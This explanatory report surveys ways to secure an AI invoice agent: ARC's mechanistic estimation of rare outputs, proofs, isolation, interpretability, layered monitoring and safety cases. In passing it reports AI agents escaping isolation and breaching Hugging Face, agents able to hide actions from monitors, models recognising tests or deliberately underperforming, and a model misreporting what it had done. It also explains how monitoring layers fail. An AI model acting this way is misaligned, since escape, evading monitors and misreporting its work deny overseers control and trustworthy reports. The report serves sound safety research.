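*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero. It also reports that extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The paper proposes reaching the rare event in stages and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. For example, if each of six stages has a one in ten chance given the stage before, the rare event has a one in a million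 chance.

### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since set itself a clearer target. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation that a program could use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling, with the same amount of computation. ARC expects a much larger advantage over sampling for networks with a lot of structure. For example, if a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one in a million chance, its probability is one in 10¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability from about three million samples, while direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

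The program must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not defined precisely. Roughly, its estimate cannot rest on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If the agent made 1,000 clean test payments, a mechanistic estimate would count those 1,000 as clean but would not extend that result to other payments without a reason based on how the network works. This rule is meant to address models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

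ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as long as the network and just as unreadable. The estimating program would take an explanation as input, so the company would have to trust the program without being able to follow how it reached its estimates.

The most advanced result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with 327,680 weights and four hidden layers of 256 units each. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For a single unit max(0, z), where z follows a standard bell curve, the average can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Sampling would take about 3,400 runs to get within roughly 0.01 of that. For a whole network, the method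 tracks averages, the correlations between units, and further quantities called *cumulants* that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

This method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computation, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage grew for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than sampling could handle with similar computation. It often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised the code.

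However, the method depends on the network having random weights, and so having learned nothing. Training can create the kind of complicated dependence between units that the method leaves out. ARC hopes to record these dependences as training creates them and pass them to the estimating program. Another reason to watch the training is that a finished network could be impossible to understand from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, a company that bought the finished model would depend on its developer to have kept a record of the dependences.

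The company would also need a formula for the invoices it expects and a program that recognises harm. Nobody can yet write such a program for the report. ARC's researcher says the question of what to aim for is the most neglected part of the agenda.

### How far this is from current models

These results are hard to rank by size alone, because the larger networks come with weaker claims.

| Method | Network | Result |
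|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | Trained, 8,320 adjustable numbers | Accuracy of at least 95.3% |
| Extraction of code | Trained, at most 81 numbers of memory | Correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks |
| Estimate from the weights alone | Random, 327,680 weights | More accurate than sampling |
| Rare-output estimate from runs | Trained, at least 25 million adjustable numbers | More accurate than sampling, but no guarantee |

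Some openly available language models have 70 billion adjustable numbers, about eight million times as many as the networks in the compact proofs. The difference in how hard they are to prove things about is probably even larger, because those networks have only one layer and do a task simple enough to define in a sentence.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, shows the difficulty more clearly. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers. Another has 432 parameters and does the same for ten numbers, with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers found that five of its 16 units keep track of maximums, such as the largest number so far, and they used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the remaining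 units have tangled connections, and the researchers could not calculate the trained network's accuracy from its parameters as efficiently as they could estimate it by testing the network on random inputs. About 450 tests are enough to measure the accuracy to within roughly one percentage point.

ARC has made this network a public challenge, and the clearest early sign of progress would be a method that matched sampling on it and on others trained in the same way. Progress on compact proofs would be a bound that stays useful as researchers add layers, and progress on extraction would be a verified program taken from a transformer for a task that nobody already knew how to program. ARC's researcher admits that his group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. He writes that good small examples would be a huge win and that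 continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

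## Choosing between the approaches and combining them

Nobody can yet turn an understanding of a full-sized language model into a proof about it. A company that has to decide now whether to run an invoice agent must choose among proofs about the surrounding software, restrictions, and incomplete evidence from inside the network. The choice is easier if the company takes one harm at a time:

1. Describe the harm in one sentence and set the largest acceptable loss.
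2. Ask whether the harm breaks a boundary property, which a program can check, or a content property.
3. Ask what could cause the harm, and whether anyone would search for gaps in a safeguard.
4. Suppose the model is much more capable than its tests suggested, and ask which safeguards would still work.
5. Choose a safeguard and list the ways the harm could still happen. Take each item on that list back to step 1, until the remaining losses are acceptable.

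How much ordinary testing helps depends on the cause of the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, separates mistakes, where a system doesn't know that it is causing harm, from misuse by a person and from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. DeepMind's researchers expect standard engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to reduce mistakes drastically, because nobody is trying to cause them. A fraudster or a misaligned model can look for cases that the tests missed.

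A payment to an unlisted account breaks a boundary property. Suppose the company could bear a loss of $50,000. Fraudsters will search for gaps, but no argument from them or from a more capable model can make the payment program allow an exception. The company therefore uses that program, proves that it follows the policy, and isolates the agent so that its only route to the bank is through the program.

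The isolation may still have a flaw, staff may have approved a fraudster's account, and the agent may pay a listed supplier for goods that never arrived. Detecting missing goods is a content problem if the invoice is the only evidence, because a program can't determine from an invoice whether a delivery came. If the warehouse signs for everything it receives, the program can require a signed record with the same order number. The company then has another boundary property to protect, and has to trust the warehouse staff.

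Whether a report is misleading is a content property, and no available safeguard reliably prevents misleading reports, but the company can restrict some of the actions they might lead to. If the agent describes an overcharge as routine, the company loses money when the manager accepts the new price. Its software could reject any price rise above 5% until a second person, who hasn't read the report, has compared the price with the contract. The software would require that person's approval however persuasive the report was. The rule doesn't help when a report leads the manager to do nothing, for example by making a supplier with repeated short deliveries sound reliable.

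The table compares the approaches for both harms. Nobody can specify "does not mislead", so in the report rows the proof shows instead that every figure matches the accounts.

| | Proof | Restriction | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments:** claim | Whatever the model requests, the payment program pays listed accounts only | The agent can reach the bank only through the payment program | A known pattern appears inside the model when an invoice names an unlisted account |
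| What the company must trust | The list, the policy, the proof checker, the hardware and the isolation | The isolation software and the people who configure it | The labelled examples, and that the pattern means the same on new invoices |
| Usefulness lost | None beyond the limits that the program enforces | About 30 invoices a day go to a clerk | Little; false alarms take up staff time |
| As capability grows | The theorem holds, but the isolation it assumes may not | Weaker if the model can find flaws in the isolation | Unknown; a new model may work differently inside |
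| Available today | Yes, for a small program | Yes | Yes, but a simple comparison with the list works better |
| **Report:** claim | Every figure matches the accounts | One page reaches one manager, who can't accept a large price rise alone | An alarm sounds if the model recognises an overcharge and calls it routine |
| What the company must trust | The accounts, and that correct figures are enough to inform the manager | The second person's judgement | That deception leaves a readable sign, and that the examples resemble real deception |
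| Usefulness lost | Free explanations, if the company proves the whole format | Detail and speed | Little; false alarms take up staff time |
| As capability grows | The figures stay correct, but the model may mislead better with true ones | Weaker if the second person also reads persuasive text | Unknown; the alarm may fall silent without anyone noticing |
| Available today | For the figures only | Yes | As an alarm with no established detection rate |

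For payments, proof and restriction depend on each other, because containment verification assumes that isolation blocks every other route. No comparable pair of methods exists for the report, so the company must rely on several incomplete safeguards and work out how often they would all fail at once.

### How much a second safeguard adds

Suppose a fraud filter and a clerk each miss one forged invoice in 100. If their failures are independent, they both miss one forged invoice in 10,000. At ten forged invoices a day, one gets through about every three years.

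Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause that makes both fail together. This happens once in 1,000 cases. The other failures, 0.9% for each safeguard, are still independent, so the total is

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or about once in 925 cases. About four forged invoices now get through each year. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so improving the two safeguards in other ways hardly helps. Even a third safeguard with the same error rate, if the shared cause defeats it too, only brings the figure to about one in 1,000. One that fails independently of the other two brings it to one in 92,500.

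A mistaken specification could cause several safeguards to fail together. If the filter and the clerk both consult a list that contains a fraudster's account, both will approve the payment. Two monitoring models trained on similar data may miss the same kind of deception. Separate barriers may also run the same faulty code. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, while testing its defences, found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that several popular web programs use. The flaw could let an attacker run code on any of the affected systems.

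The company could check the one-in-10,000 figure directly, but by the rule of three it would need 30,000 trials in which no forged invoice got past both safeguards. A smaller test is to collect 100 forged invoices that got past the filter and show them to the clerk, who should miss about one if the failures are independent and about 11 if they have the shared cause. This works only if the 100 invoices are typical of what gets past the filter, and they would stop being typical if a fraudster discovered the shared cause, because the fraudster would then use it every time.

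It is therefore better to pair safeguards that fail for different reasons. A deception probe pairs well with a clerk who compares prices with contracts, because the clerk can catch overcharges that the agent never noticed. DeepMind's researchers similarly recommend that the team attacking a safeguard be separate from the team that built it, because the two might otherwise have the same blind spots.

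Several layers of monitoring aren't necessarily several safeguards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI first uses probes on a model's internal activity, then other models that review its reasoning and tool use, then agents that can read the full record and decide whether a person should intervene. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the probes as checking every token and passing possible problems on to automated investigators. If the later stages see only what the probes pass on, they can reduce false alarms but can't catch problems the probes missed. A real problem would then raise an alarm only if every stage recognised it, so three stages that each recognise 90% of the real problems they see would together catch about 73%.

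OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though OpenAI built the system after studying the attack. The September escape was a new case, and a person began reviewing that alert three minutes after it sounded. Monitoring can also have gaps. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

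### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether all this evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts from a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

The invoice company might claim that no money will go to a fraudster's account in the next three months. Three smaller claims would support this:

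- Every payment goes through the payment program. The evidence is a series of attempts to get round it.
- The program pays listed accounts only. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
- Every listed account belongs to a real supplier. The evidence is a record of telephone checks.

The argument needs all three to be true. If the chance of error is at most 1% for the first, negligible for the second and at most 2% for the third, the chance that the argument fails is at most about 3%. Adding the chances is valid even if the errors share a cause. By this calculation, the company would do better to spend its money on a second telephone call, which might halve the risk, than on a better proof, which would change almost nothing.

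DeepMind's researchers describe two kinds of safety case against misuse. One argues that the model lacks the ability to do the harm. The other accepts that it has the ability and relies on tests in which people try hard to break the safeguards. Because a real attacker might put in more effort, the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. An argument from inability won't work for the invoice report, because any model that can write a useful report can write a misleading one. Such an argument is also weak if the model might hide its abilities. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it would deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities or undermine monitoring.

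In 2026 OpenAI began to apply the idea to training, when a model can already do damage if it escapes. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

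The documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists some of the measures. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds in advance that block further progress if crossed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with an unresolved finding about test awareness, which shows why such a threshold would be useful. Developers should also store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

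Other rules concern who decides. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team must write a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team must answer it. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument. Software also pauses a run if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

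A dissent and several vetoes make it less likely that one person's mistake will get past every check, though all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. The Indian Express adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would give developers more data on how often the layers of safeguards are needed.

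David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, argues more broadly that AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear power and aviation industries, and fix problems only after they emerge (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, that model did worse in tests than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. This is close to the invoice agent's second harm. The test evidence was strong enough to stop the release, but OpenAI has not attributed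 the decision to a safety case.

### What the disagreements depend on

Tegmark and Omohundro describe proof as the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one that people have extremely good reason to believe is safe. Where no proof exists, they expect malicious AGIs to find and exploit the weakness. They would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make those chips. They compare their plan to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware itself would block unapproved programs.

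DeepMind's researchers accept that some approaches could give more general theoretical guarantees, but are unsure whether those approaches will be ready in time. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to current training and use. Their plan is to train the model to behave well, and also to monitor and restrict it as if it were an untrusted insider in case the training fails.

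The two groups therefore disagree about whether the tools for proof will be ready before the systems that need them. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to soon make it much easier to prove software correct, and the four-week Signal proof supports this. But there has been no comparable progress on specifying "safe for humans" or on building a world model detailed enough to support such a specification. On present evidence, proofs will probably be ready in time for payment programs and encryption, but DeepMind's doubt is justified for most other harms.

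They also differ on how suddenly capabilities will grow. DeepMind's researchers assume that capabilities will not jump sharply for a given increase in computing power and research effort, so developers can test safeguards on each generation of models before the next arrives. If a large jump did occur, safeguards tested on the previous generation might fail with little warning. Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees that hold no matter how intelligent an AI is.

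Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues for many partial defences in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He expects no single insight to solve AI safety, just as none has solved computer security. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but its death rate per passenger kilometre took 50 years to fall about 100-fold, and he doubts that AI developers have that long. He also considers detection more important than prevention, because an attacker has to get past a system that only refuses harmful requests just once but has to escape a monitor's notice on every attempt. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of noticing each attempt, an attacker who makes 22 has about a 90% chance of being noticed at least once, though this advantage disappears when a single attempt does all the damage.

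Barak disagrees with Tegmark and Omohundro about whether a very capable attacker can get through all the layers at once. The answer depends on whether the layers share weaknesses. If they don't, an attacker has to find several flaws, but a single flaw in shared software may defeat every barrier that uses it. The 2026 incidents support both sides. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in almost all of the connections left open, yet monitoring caught the September escape after isolation had failed.

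Barak also disagrees with Amodei about interpretability, which Barak considers neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He suspects that networks are too messy inside for any readable description to be right in 99.999% of cases. Amodei's hope for a reliable scan depends on networks being tidier than Barak suspects. Barak would use interpretability to diagnose problems, for instance to compare how much deception two training methods produce. Investigators have found planted flaws in auditing exercises, which supports this diagnostic use, but nobody has come close to describing a whole language model with 99.999% accuracy.

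People who think restriction only works temporarily, as Bostrom did, expect a capable enough system to find a way out or persuade someone to let it out. OpenAI has moved towards this view, writing in November that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, and that alignment matters more as models gain broader access. Tegmark and Omohundro would expect the same of a system behind a barrier that nobody has proved secure. They disagree with the first group about whether engineers can prove a barrier secure down to the hardware, and whether a useful system can work entirely behind one. The invoice agent's payments come close to meeting both conditions, but its report meets neither, because a person has to read it.

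DeepMind's researchers and Barak differ mainly in how sure they are about timing. Barak expects AGI within two to four years, while DeepMind's researchers are highly uncertain and call 2030 only plausible. Both rely on layers of safeguards. They are more hopeful than people who think restriction only delays the problem, because better AI also makes better monitors, which could help safeguards keep pace. That depends on whether monitors improve as fast as the models they monitor. Developers could measure this by planting misbehaviour in each new model and publishing how much of it the previous generation's monitors catch.
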